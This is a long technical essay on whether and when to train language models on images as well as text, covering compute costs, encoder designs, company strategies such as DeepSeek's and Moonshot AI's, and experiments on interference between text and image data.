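Comparing the many image-accepting models that companies have already released would cost far less than 60 training runs, but those models differ in several ways at once. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling in 2026 without an encoder, and its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters. Brown and colleagues point out that such models also differ in their data, their compute and the parts they inherit from earlier training, so comparing them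 cannot isolate the effect of the encoder.

Inherited parts make experiments harder to interpret. A model that starts from a finished language model has already learned a great deal, and Tong and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell what it learned from training on text and images together. A model with a ready-made encoder also differs from an encoder-free one in three ways at once: the encoder's earlier training, the parameters reserved for images, and the position of those parameters before the backbone.

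### Finding a measure

The text loss is calculated from probabilities and the image loss from distances between vectors. The two have no common unit, so a developer cannot say how large a drop in image loss makes up for a given rise in text loss. Image losses also cannot be compared between models that represent images differently, because the distances are between different kinds of vectors.

Caption losses have a similar problem in that they are a poor guide to which model understands pictures better. Brown and colleagues trained a small model on machine-written captions, and its loss on new captions of the same kind was 1.10. When they used original web captions for both training and testing, the loss was 2.83. Yet VQA accuracy was similar, at 36.3% and 35.5%. Web captions are harder to predict, which raises the loss.

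Wu and colleagues measure progress by the training loss, citing in part the lack of solid multimodal validation metrics. Developers normally prefer the loss on data held back from training, because a model can memorise examples it sees repeatedly. Wu and colleagues argue that their models see each token roughly once, so the loss on a batch, calculated before the model learns from it, is close to the loss on new data. They analyse the loss on text and the loss on image-text data separately, which avoids blending the two into one number. However, neither loss shows how well the model can use a picture.

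Models with the same blended loss can perform very differently. Brown and colleagues found two models with the same average loss over captions, illustrated documents and text, although one scored 4.8 points higher on VQA. Across their models, the loss on held-out captions alone had a correlation of −0.96 with VQA accuracy, so it can serve as a substitute that takes little compute when every model trains on the same captions.

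VQA scores also need careful interpretation. A text-only model given blank pictures scored 28.0%, because many questions have answers that a model can guess without the picture. Only the part of a score above 28% comes from using the picture, so a difference between 39% and 44% is larger than it seems. Some tests miss differences that show up on VQA. The encoder-free design was 5.2 points behind the design with an encoder on VQA, but it scored 79.5% against 78.9% when models had to pick the correct caption for a picture from two options.

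### Controlled experiments

To isolate the effect of each choice, Brown and colleagues train every part from random starting values, including the encoders they train beforehand. They use the same text and image sources, backbone designs and optimisation settings for all models, and compare models at equal lifetime compute. At 2.34 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a text-only model gets 47,700 updates and one with an encoder gets 45,300.

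Using the same settings for every design can favour one of them. Brown and colleagues chose their image share of 30% by testing a model with an encoder, and a different share might suit an encoder-free model better. They did repeat the comparison at half and twice the standard learning rate on two small budgets, and the encoder-free model was behind each time. They also trained the encoders on the same images as everything else, so the results do not rule out a benefit from released encoders, which have learned from additional data.

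Training normally begins with a high learning rate, for fast progress, and ends with a low one, which lets the parameters settle. Tong and colleagues lower the rate along a curve whose length they fix before the run begins. Halfway through, the rate is still high, so a copy of the model saved then is not a fair substitute for one trained on half the budget, and each budget needs its own run. Another remedy reduces the computation needed to test several budgets.

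With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, one run can produce models for many training budgets. Brown and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 4,000 updates, hold it constant, and then lower it linearly to 5% of its peak over the last 10% of training. Because the constant phase is the same however long the run will be, they can copy the model at any point in that phase, lower the rate on the copy to get a finished model, and let the original continue.

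For the smaller backbone, they tested seven budgets from 6.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Seven separate runs would take 4.1 × 10²² FLOPs, while one long constant phase and seven short decays take 1.6 × 10²², about 40% as much. In the 60-run example, finished models at a quarter and half of the full budget would add only 7.5% to the total and let the developer check whether the ranking changes with longer training.

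Runs that add images late can share compute in a similar way. Suppose the three entry times in the example are the start, a quarter of the way through and halfway through. Then 40 of the 60 runs begin with text alone, and the developer can train that text-only stretch once and branch the runs from it, which saves the equivalent of 14.5 full runs.

Small models can also stand in for larger ones. Brown and colleagues fitted their VQA formula to backbones of 0.6 to 3.2 billion parameters, and it predicted the accuracy of the 6.4-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.95 points and a maximum of 1.8. That is accurate enough to distinguish designs that differ by five points, but not the three encoder designs that scored within half a point of one another.

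## Three positions on how to pay for images

Developers have responded to these costs in three ways. Some finish the language model first and add vision later, or leave it out for now. Some mix a modest share of images into pre-training from early on. Others train on about as much image and video data as text, and also train the model to generate images and video. Companies do switch approaches. The Chinese company DeepSeek released text-only models in April 2026, and by September it had released one that trained on images from the first step.

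### Finish the language model first

Training a language model and a vision encoder takes most of the compute that a model with vision needs. A developer who already has both can join them by training only the part in between.

Meta took this route with Llama 3, a family of language models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the models on text and then inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer, which lets text tokens draw on the output of a vision encoder. The image tokens stay outside the text sequence, so the model never runs them through its feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Meta froze the original parameters, which guaranteed that text-only performance would not change. The approach also let the language and vision teams work in parallel and avoided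 competition between the two kinds of data. In the biggest model, however, the added layers came to about 100 billion parameters.

Outside developers have since attached vision encoders to DeepSeek's open models. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* uses a cross-attention adapter to connect the language model V4-Flash to the vision encoder of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Text-only requests bypass the added parts. To build *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision (NVFP4)*, a developer with the username a480 froze V4-Flash and the encoder of Kimi K2.6 and trained only a small connector that feeds the encoder's output into the language model.

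Training a connector of this kind takes little compute, but a frozen backbone is not free. The connector sits below the backbone, so the caption's error has to travel back through every layer to reach it. Of the usual six operations per parameter, only the two that would update the backbone itself disappear. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so the cost per token falls from 78 to 52 billion FLOPs. For one billion captioned pictures of 306 tokens each, the backbone takes

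4 × (13 × 10⁹) × (306 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs

DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA's model card *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. Pre-training V4-Flash took at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A developer who downloads the model can therefore train a connector on a billion pictures with less than 1% of that compute.

A late vision stage can contain a high proportion of images and still cost little, because it is short. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA compressed the language part of a model that accepts images, using only text. It then restored the model's vision by retraining the adapter and fine-tuning on a mixture weighted towards images, with little or no loss of text accuracy. The data blend it drew on had 54 billion tokens, 47.5% of them vision tokens before the reweighting. DeepSeek pre-trained its newest model on 45 trillion tokens,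 about 800 times as many.

The other half of the argument is about priorities. *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, an August 2026 article by Cheng for the news site KrASIA, quotes researchers at Chinese AI companies. One calls multimodality "more like an add-on" to a model whose main purpose is to complete tasks. Another says a team optimising for both text and vision needs a larger model or more data than a team with a single goal. Several sources say a company has to reach the top tier in coding before anything else it offers will matter much.

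A large text-only model can also work with pictures if character-recognition software or a small vision model first turns them into text, labels or coordinates for it to reason about. For reading a few fields off a form, this may take less compute than running the whole image through a large backbone repeatedly.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that training AI effectively does not require multimodality, but that companies will eventually have to develop it. Cheng interprets this as a view about when to develop it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given a reason to expect a lot from training on text. He calls text "a projection of the world" because people have already condensed many facts about the world into language.

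### Train on both from early on

Moonshot AI holds that models should train on images and text together. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the usual practice as adding images late in training at a share of 50% or more, which treats vision as an extra. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot instead kept images at a constant, moderate share, which had worked better in its own experiment than adding them later at higher shares. The joint run covered about 15 trillion text and vision tokens.

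Moonshot AI expects skills to carry over between text and images if the same parameters have processed both for long enough, and it relied on this when fine-tuning the model. Training on images does not automatically teach a model to use tools on a picture, such as cropping it or measuring an object in it. Developers usually teach this with worked examples that people write, but these are scarce and tend to cover only simple diagrams and operations. Moonshot AI instead fine-tuned on text alone, using examples that handle images through short Python programs. The model could then count objects, locate them and read text in real pictures. Adding visual examples at this stage made the results worse. The company also reports that later reinforcement learning on visual tasks, which rewards the model for correct answers, improved its scores on text-only tests.

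If this transfer is general, joint pre-training recovers part of its cost in the later stages, because the developer needs fewer expensive visual examples. But Moonshot AI describes joint pre-training only as the likely cause. It did not try the same fine-tuning on a model with vision added late, so the text examples might have worked on that model too.

A more practical argument comes from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that builds a web page can take a screenshot, look at the result and correct the code. The browser platform Puter planted five visual faults in a website, and Kimi K3 found all five by comparing screenshots, with no false alarms. A researcher quoted by Cheng describes the alternative as a "blind" language model with a small assistant that can see. The assistant has to describe the screen in words before the main model can judge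 it, and the description leaves out detail. In reinforcement learning, a single model can also look at the page it has made and learn from what it sees within the same training episode.

The same researchers concede that this is expensive. One says a unified model takes more resources than a text model and a vision model combined. Another says each new batch of image data can weaken the model's text comprehension, coding or mathematics, so the team has to readjust the proportions each time.

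Kimi K2.5 is also built on an earlier text model, despite the word "native". Moonshot AI had already pre-trained that model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens of text, and the joint run on text and images used another 15 trillion tokens. At 32 billion active parameters, each run took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the joint run began from K2's finished weights, as the description implies, half of the backbone's total training compute went to text alone. K2.5 then differs from a model with vision added later mainly because its second run was so long and had a low share of images.

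### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with image input built in. Cheng contrasts it with DeepSeek V4 and attributes the difference to the companies' judgements about timing and cost, since both expect vision to matter in the long run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, and DeepSeek's documents give the sizes. DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, came out after Cheng's article.

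| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | July 2026 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 284 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 13 billion | 16 billion |
| Training FLOPs per token (6N) | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Images in pre-training | From early on | None | From the first step |

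Training on a token takes eight times as many FLOPs in Kimi K3 as in V4-Flash. A picture of 1,024 tokens would take 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs in K3 and 8.0 × 10¹³ in V4-Flash. The larger the backbone, the more compute a developer saves by leaving images out or shrinking them.

DeepSeek (2026) launched V4 in April with claims about coding, agents and long documents, and did not mention images. NVIDIA's model card for the July version of V4-Flash lists text as the only training data. DeepSeek kept that version's architecture and size and changed only the training that follows pre-training. The July version scored higher on DeepSeek's own coding and agent benchmarks than the earlier preview of V4-Pro, which has almost four times as many active parameters. Cheng considers this the best argument for waiting, because a company has little reason to spend the same effort on vision while such cheap improvements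 are still available.

A few weeks later, in August, DeepSeek offered an experimental V4-Flash with image input. It charged at most 384 tokens per image and said the model matched the original V4-Flash on text. In September, it replaced both versions with V4.1-Flash and began to phase out V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026).

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on images from the start of pre-training. As the company describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the corpus had 45 trillion tokens, with seven tokens of text-only data for every token of multimodal data. The multimodal eighth is 5.6 trillion tokens. It includes captions and the text of illustrated documents, and it took

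6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (5.6 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOPs

or 1.7 times the compute of GPT-3. Some of that was not extra. Where a document existed both as plain text and with its pictures, DeepSeek dropped the plain version and kept the illustrated one, so the model still learned from the words.

DeepSeek trained the vision encoder beforehand on about 47 billion captioned images of at most 224 × 224 pixels. Each image has up to 256 patches, for a total of at most about 12 trillion. An encoder with 32 layers of width 1,024 has about 0.4 billion parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of 12Ld², so the image side of this stage took at most 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs. That is about 5% of the compute the backbone used for the multimodal data.

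DeepSeek's change of course does not settle which method produces the better model. The company also changed the architecture, the text data and the optimiser in the same release, so nobody can tell from the scores what the images contributed. The change does show that a company known for frugal training found the cost acceptable at an image share of one eighth.

### Treat visual data as core training material

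Tong and colleagues describe text as a human abstraction, a lossy compression of reality that misses much of its physics and geometry. They also say that good text is nearly used up, while the supply of images and video is practically endless. They want models to treat vision as a "first-class citizen" next to language. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's senior authors, has argued elsewhere that people never put most of their knowledge into text.

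Their largest data mixtures reflect this, combining 520 billion tokens of text with about 520 billion tokens of visual material, so the multimodal share is one half, compared with DeepSeek's one eighth. The visual half can include captioned pictures, video sampled at one frame a second, and recordings of movement through a space. For these recordings, the model receives a view and a movement described in words, and has to predict the next view. A model that does this well can, in principle, predict the result of an action before taking it, which researchers call world modelling.

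People who hold this position want models to generate images as well as read them, partly so that they can learn from video. A silent clip has no words to predict, so a model with a loss only on text learns nothing from it, no matter how many FLOPs it takes to process. A loss on images gives the model something to predict in every frame. The model can also learn more from a captioned picture, for nearly the same compute, because the loss can cover the image positions as well as the caption. Predicting a patch of sky may not teach a model as much as predicting a word, but the model at least learns something from positions it has to process anyway.

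At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, 49 million hours of video would match the 45 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's corpus. Adding that video to the training run would double its compute.

It is hard to establish how close developers are to running out of text. Tong and colleagues cite Sutskever for the claim that text is running out and do not measure the supply themselves. The text-only seven eighths of DeepSeek's data comes to 39 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 32 trillion it trained V4 on, so at least one developer still found more text. The 39 trillion figure overstates the supply, because DeepSeek trains on some documents more than once. There is also an argument for visual data that does not depend on scarcity. If text leaves out much of how objects move and fit together, more text would not fill the gap, but Sutskever and LeCun disagree about whether text leaves this out.

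*Rho-1* (2026), from the AI company Reka, makes the argument by showing what a finished model can do. Reka trained the model, which has 19 billion parameters, from scratch. It reads and generates text, images and video, and also produces actions for robots. In a single demonstration conversation, the model draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, animates the picture as a drone shot, turns the scene into a snowstorm, and explains how the two videos differ.

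Most systems would divide this work between a language model that plans and specialist models that draw, film and describe. Reka objects that each handover adds delay and that each specialist model receives only its own narrow request. Rho-1 keeps everything in one context. One stream handles the text and clean images, another handles the noisy images being generated, and the two streams share attention. One output predicts the next word, and another predicts how to remove noise from a picture. Reka expects the design to improve as a whole because training can adjust every part at once, and it regards such a design as a requirement for AI that acts in the physical world.

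Both models are much smaller than Kimi K3. Tong and colleagues' default model uses 1.5 billion parameters per token. Rho-1 uses at most 19 billion, so training it takes at most 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, less than a fifth of what K3 needs. Training on a half-visual corpus would take far more compute at K3's size, and neither project shows whether the results would justify it.

### Where they part

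Whether training on images harms language ability matters most to developers who add vision to an existing language model. Freezing the language model protects its text ability only if training on images would have damaged it. If the damage is small or temporary, freezing still saves compute, but it prevents the shared weights from learning from images. Researchers quoted by Cheng expect the damage, while Moonshot AI expects each kind of data to help the model learn from the other.

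The timing and share of images determine how much text a developer can train on with a fixed budget. If DeepSeek had kept its 45 trillion tokens and raised the multimodal share from one eighth to one half, it would have lost 17 trillion tokens of text-only data. Tong and colleagues would consider that reasonable if the text would have been repetitive or poor, but it is a large sacrifice for a company that sells a coding assistant. A developer that introduces images early also cannot reuse a finished language model, unless it follows Moonshot AI and trains the model on another 15 trillion tokens.

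A developer also has to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Kimi K3 has 6.5 times as many active parameters as V4.1-Flash, so the same compute would train it on less than a sixth as many tokens. If extra data helps more than extra size for images, but less for text, no single split suits both, which strengthens the case for giving each kind of data its own experts.

Opinions on the encoder do not follow the three positions. Tong and colleagues, who want the most visual data, use a frozen, ready-made SigLIP 2 encoder by default. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's 401-million-parameter encoder from scratch. DeepSeek trained its own, froze it for the first 28 trillion tokens of pre-training, and then updated it along with the backbone.

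The number of tokens per image depends on what people will use the model for. DeepSeek merges each block of 3 × 3 patches, so one token covers 42 × 42 pixels, and a picture of 1,344 × 1,344 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek shrinks larger pictures to fit, so a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot gets about 1,000 tokens at most, compared with 2,691 in Claude. The difference hardly matters for a holiday photograph, but an agent that has to read small print on a screen may need the extra tokens, and it uses them again with every new screenshot.

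## Does image data weaken a model's language ability?

Training on images can make a model worse at text in two ways. With a fixed compute budget, image tokens displace text tokens, so the model trains on less text. The model can also end up worse at text than a text-only model trained on the same amount of text, an effect called interference.

Replacing text with images can weaken a model's language ability because the images interfere with language learning or because the model sees less text, and these two effects are easy to confuse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, by researchers at Meta and Oxford, trained a series of models on one trillion tokens each and varied only the mixture. Text perplexity worsened from 15.48 to 15.98 when the share of text fell from 90% to half. The half-text model had 400 billion fewer text tokens to learn from, which could explain the whole difference.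 An experiment can detect interference only if it keeps the amount of text constant.

### Competition in the first mixed-data models

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, looked for interference between types of data in more than 250 training runs. The runs covered seven types, including text, images, captioned images, speech and code, and models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They converted each image into 1,024 discrete codes.

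For one kind of data, they used a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss the model could ever reach. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. For an equal mixture of two kinds of data, i and j, they averaged the two separate losses and added terms for the interaction:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½ [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β′

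C is the maximum benefit the two kinds of data can give each other, and the last two terms measure their competition. If C is larger than the competition terms combined, the mixed model outperforms two separate models, each trained on the same number of tokens of its own kind. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this point the competition barrier. Their fitted law predicted that a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens, would be past the barrier for speech and text. They trained one, and it outperformed the single-purpose models.

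*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that C is a constant, while the competition terms shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow. Under the formula, any pair of data types with a positive C must therefore cross the barrier at some size. Results from the large speech model confirmed this prediction for one pair, which did not include images.

Meta ran into another form of the problem in 2024 when it trained Chameleon, which predicts words and image codes with the same weights. Training became unstable, and one remedy was QK-Norm, a change to the attention step. Attention multiplies a "query" vector from one token by a "key" vector from another to get a score, which determines how much information passes between them. If these vectors keep growing during training, the scores grow too, and the updates can become erratic. QK-Norm rescales both vectors to a standard size before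 the multiplication. It has since become common. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, credit Chameleon for it and use it in all their models.

### Captions, video and unfamiliar text

QK-Norm keeps training stable, but a stable run can still produce a model that is worse at text. Tong and colleagues tested for this by training one model on 520 billion tokens of text and three others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Training the mixed models took about twice the compute, so the comparison measures whether visual data interferes with language ability, but not how much ability a model loses when visual data replaces some of its text.

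On held-out web text, the model that also trained on silent video had slightly better perplexity than the text-only model. The model that trained on web images with their original captions had the worst perplexity, and a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of movement was slightly worse than text alone. Since video did no harm, Tong and colleagues argue that the damage comes from the captions. Captions are written differently from web pages, and learning to produce them shifts some of the model's parameters towards that kind of writing.

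To check this, they measured how far the captions were from their web text. They used an embedding model to turn 100,000 samples from each collection into vectors, then compared the two average vectors. A distance of zero would mean the averages point in the same direction.

| Captions | Distance from web text |
|---|---|
| Original web captions | 0.196 |
| Stock photographs | 0.215 |
| Machine-written captions | 0.286 |

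The more distant captions worsened text perplexity more. The machine-written ones are unusual because the captioning model was instructed to name the main subject first and never to begin with "A", "An" or "The". But three collections are few for a correlation, and an average vector ignores how varied a collection is. Tong and colleagues also did not train a model on the captions without the pictures, which would have tested the explanation directly. Avoiding unusual captions also has a drawback, since the machine-written ones gave the best results on visual questions.

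The result for video depends on which text the model has to predict. Tong and colleagues also tested on Notes, an in-house collection that differs more from the training text. On Notes, every mixture, including the one with video, did worse than text alone. Similarly, in a grid of smaller runs, adding image tokens to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on web text and slightly worsened it on Notes. Tong and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with more training but did not test this.

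*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* partly supports the caption explanation. The researchers held text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of other data. Text perplexity and benchmark scores became slightly worse when they added captioned images for the model to describe, but text performance only fluctuated when they added images for the model to generate. The caption explanation predicts this difference, because the model writes captions only when it describes images.

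Captions cannot account for everything, however. In another experiment, the same researchers paired 50 billion text tokens with 50 billion tokens of mostly uncaptioned images and compared each result with a text-only model:

| Visual data | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the trivial images helped the model with text, while realistic ones hurt it slightly. The researchers think any second task can teach the shared layers something useful, but a hard task also uses up capacity that text needs. Photographs raised perplexity, which was about 16, by roughly half a percent. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of it could be due to chance. The small penalty for video differs from what Tong and colleagues found on web text with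 ten times as much data.

### Separate parameters for text and images

If text and images compete for capacity, giving each its own parameters should help. Tong and colleagues compared a model that sends all tokens through the same feed-forward networks with one that has separate networks for text and images. In both models, attention runs over text and image tokens together. Each token passes through only one of the two separate networks, so the FLOPs do not change. Text perplexity was 15.13 with separate networks and 15.93 with shared ones, a reduction of about 5%.

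*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* identifies which parts of a layer benefit from separation. The researchers paired web text with plain backgrounds to make any effect easy to see, and again compared the results with a text-only model.

| Parts with separate copies for text and images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | +0.272 |
| Feed-forward networks | −0.211 |
| Feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 |
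| Feed-forward networks, attention and final normalisation | About zero |

Separate attention also stopped text and image tokens from exchanging information, which removed most of the benefit. When all three parts were separate, the model behaved like two independent models, so its text performance matched the text-only baseline. The design with separate feed-forward networks still lost 0.075 with natural photographs, so separating those networks reduces interference from realistic images but doesn't remove it.

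A mixture of experts lets training decide how to divide the model's capacity between text and images. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts per layer, 16 of them active for each token, and reached a perplexity of 12.49, compared with 15.06 for two fixed networks. Most of that gain is weak evidence of reduced interference, because experts also improve models trained only on text. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the mixed model with experts did slightly worse than a text-only model with experts, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0. Without experts, the mixed model did slightly better, at 13.3 against 13.6.

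The experts specialise without any instruction to do so. Tong and colleagues ran held-out text and images through the trained model and recorded how often the router sent tokens of each kind to each expert. They counted an expert as a text expert if it was chosen more than three times as often for text tokens as for image tokens, as a vision expert if the reverse was true, and as multimodal otherwise. There were far more text experts than vision experts, even though training penalised uneven use of the experts. Early layers consisted mostly of text experts, and vision and multimodal experts became more common in deeper layers. The Decoder's article on the study, *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, reports that text experts dominated throughout the model's 16 layers. Describing a picture and generating one used largely the same experts, with a correlation of at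 least 0.90 in every layer.

Reserving experts by hand added little further benefit. When Tong and colleagues kept one expert always active for text and another for images, perplexity fell from 14.802 to 14.785 on web text and from 27.39 to 27.16 on Notes.

Khandelwal and colleagues still found interference in mixture-of-experts models. They trained 268 models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters in total, on mixtures of text, images and audio. Their formula for the loss replaces the model's size N with an effective size for each kind of data:

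effective N = N × exp(c × (1 − h))

For text, h is the share of training tokens that are text, and c measures how the other data affects the model's capacity for text. If c were −0.5 and images made up a quarter of the tokens, the model would have the same capacity for text as a text-only model with 88% of the parameters. A similar factor adjusts the amount of data, depending on whether the other data helps or hinders learning. In the paper's fits, text and images interfered with each other, while audio had almost no effect on either.

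Several differences could explain why Tong and colleagues saw less interference. Khandelwal and colleagues represent pictures as discrete codes instead of the output of SigLIP 2. Each of their layers has one expert that every token uses and 16 others, from which the router picks two per token. These experts have G = 4 on the measure of fineness used by Tong and colleagues, whose tests showed language improving up to G = 16. The image data consists of captioned pictures, so its effect on text includes any harm from the captions. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the same experiment.

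The proportion of text in the training data also matters, at least for a model that has already learned text. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on 50 billion tokens of text, images and audio. When only 10 billion of those tokens were text, the model's text loss jumped and did not settle. When 40 billion were text, the loss followed their formula closely.

### Language helps images more than images help language

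*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that skills carry over mainly from text to images. When the researchers held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, the models improved at understanding and generating images with every increase. Learning to describe images also made models better at generating them, but learning to generate images had no clear effect on language or image understanding.

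They then repeated the test with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, so they could remove a concept from one task and keep it in another. For example, a model might see yellow objects in captions and questions but never in the images it learned to draw. It then drew yellow objects no better than a model that had never seen the colour. Shapes gave the same result, both from understanding to drawing and from drawing to understanding. The sizes, positions and numbers of objects carried over in part from understanding to drawing, but in the other direction only counting improved, and only slightly.

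Some learning showed up only after further training. The researchers took models that had drawn a colour or shape but never answered questions about it, and briefly trained them on data that included the concept. These models learned to recognise it faster than models that had never seen it, and their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher over the retraining period.

These results give developers who mainly care about language little reason to expect that training on images will be worth the compute. Text-only spatial reasoning is an exception. Wu and colleagues found that models trained partly on images were better at navigating mazes and reading maps described entirely in words, and that the advantage grew with model size.

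### How much extra compute it takes to match a text-only model

Wu and colleagues estimated how much more compute a model trained on both text and multimodal data needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. They trained models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. The models have no vision encoder, and the loss covers only text tokens. Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of multimodal data (0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the text). The estimate takes four steps.

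1. For each mixture, find the lowest text loss that any model size reached at each level of text compute. Text compute is 6N times the number of text tokens, leaving out the compute for multimodal data.
2. Fit the same type of curve to every mixture:

   text loss = E + (K ÷ text compute)^β

E and β are the same for all mixtures, and only K differs. To reach the loss that a text-only model reaches with a given compute budget, a mixed model needs K(mixed) ÷ K(text only) times as much text compute. This ratio was 0.952, 0.915 and 0.899 for the three mixtures, so all three needed less text compute. The total, including multimodal tokens, is (1 + r) times the text compute, where r is the number of multimodal tokens for each text token.

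For the 30% mixture, the result is 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169, or 16.9% more compute than the text-only model.

| Multimodal tokens, relative to text | Text compute needed | Total compute needed | Average text score, same text | Average text score, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 44.77 | 44.77 |
| 10% | 0.952 | 1.047 | 45.50 | 44.48 |
| 20% | 0.915 | 1.098 | 45.21 | 44.09 |
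| 30% | 0.899 | 1.169 | 46.03 | 44.42 |

The mixed models needed less text compute than the text-only model to reach the same text loss, so by this measure the multimodal data helped with text, though less than additional text would have. Each FLOP used on multimodal data replaced about 0.5 FLOPs of text training in the 10% mixture and about 0.37 in the 30% mixture. A run that included images at 30% would need about 0.85 × 10²⁰ more FLOPs to match the text loss of a text-only run of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Adding the multimodal tokens without changing the model or the amount of text would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ more FLOPs than the text-only run.

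The two right-hand columns give average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks for the largest model. After training on 250 billion text tokens each, all the mixed models scored higher than the text-only one, but they had used 10% to 30% more compute. The last column compares them after 250 billion total tokens, when all four had used the same compute. The mixed models then scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, but they had trained on less text, only 192 billion tokens for the 30% mixture.

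Cheng's sources worry about coding and mathematics, which some of the individual tests measure. With the same amount of text, the model trained on the 30% mixture scored 54.2% on the coding test MBPP+, compared with 48.7% for the text-only model. On school mathematics problems, the mixture model scored 52.4% and the text-only model 48.8%. The mixture model did slightly worse on a harder mathematics test and four points worse on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These scores fluctuate, and the text-only model's coding score fell by three points between its last two saved copies. Overall, the results do not suggest a general loss of coding or mathematical ability.

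The compensation figures depend on the assumptions that all the mixtures share the same E and β and that the developer can choose the best model size for each budget. Wu and colleagues warn that a model of fixed size may not recover its text loss. The fit used only budgets that at least three model sizes had reached, which excludes everything above about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, including most of the largest model's training.

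### Replacing the images with padding

Wu and colleagues changed the words and the pictures together, because multimodal data contains both. *More Than Seeing*, an October 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, separates the effects of the two with the padding experiment described earlier. The two models in each pair train on the same captions and documents, but one gets blank padding instead of the pictures.

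The pictures helped the models predict the accompanying words but made almost no difference on ordinary text. Across the six model sizes and a range of training budgets, the difference in text loss between the two models in each pair ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%, where a positive number means the model with real images did better. When Khandelwal and colleagues repeated some of their own runs with different random seeds, the loss varied by up to 0.3%, so differences this small could easily be chance. The curves relating text loss to compute were also nearly identical, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were similar.

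If the content of the pictures does not change the text loss, the benefit to text in the compensation estimate probably came from the words in the multimodal data. These include the text of illustrated web pages, which is much closer to ordinary prose than captions are. Tong and colleagues left such pages out of their training data, which may be why their captioned images hurt the model while the mixture used by Wu and colleagues helped.

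The padding experiment cannot show that captions are harmless, because both models in each pair trained on captions and there was no text-only model for comparison. It also covers only models that read images. A model that generates images must use some of its capacity to predict them, and padding does not require any prediction.

Training on images did improve text-only reasoning about space. On 15 spatial benchmarks, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained on real images and 39.9% when trained with padding. The most consistent gains were in finding objects, following routes and planning sequences of moves. On Blocksworld, where the task is to list the moves that rearrange a set of blocks, the model trained on images solved 27.6% of problems and the one trained with padding solved 21.0%. Training on images gave higher scores at five of the six model sizes.

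### Testing the question at frontier size

All these experiments used far less compute than the models that companies sell. Pre-training the backbone of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The largest runs in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, with 1.5 billion active parameters and two trillion tokens, took about 1.8 × 10²², or 240 times less. The largest run behind the compensation figures used nearly 5,000 times less compute than DeepSeek's.

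In both the 2023 formula and the one from Khandelwal and colleagues, competition for capacity shrinks as models grow, which suggests less interference at larger sizes. But neither formula was fitted to models anywhere near this size. A large company may also care about smaller losses, since a fraction of a percent on difficult code can matter to its customers. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* warns that the balance between help and competition may shift in models with more than a trillion parameters, where image generation might begin to help other abilities.

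Released models cannot settle the matter, because no company has published a text-only twin of a large model that accepts images. A controlled test would need four runs:

- text alone
- the same text plus captions and illustrated documents, with padding in place of the pictures
- the same data with the real pictures
- text alone again, with as much total compute as the run with pictures

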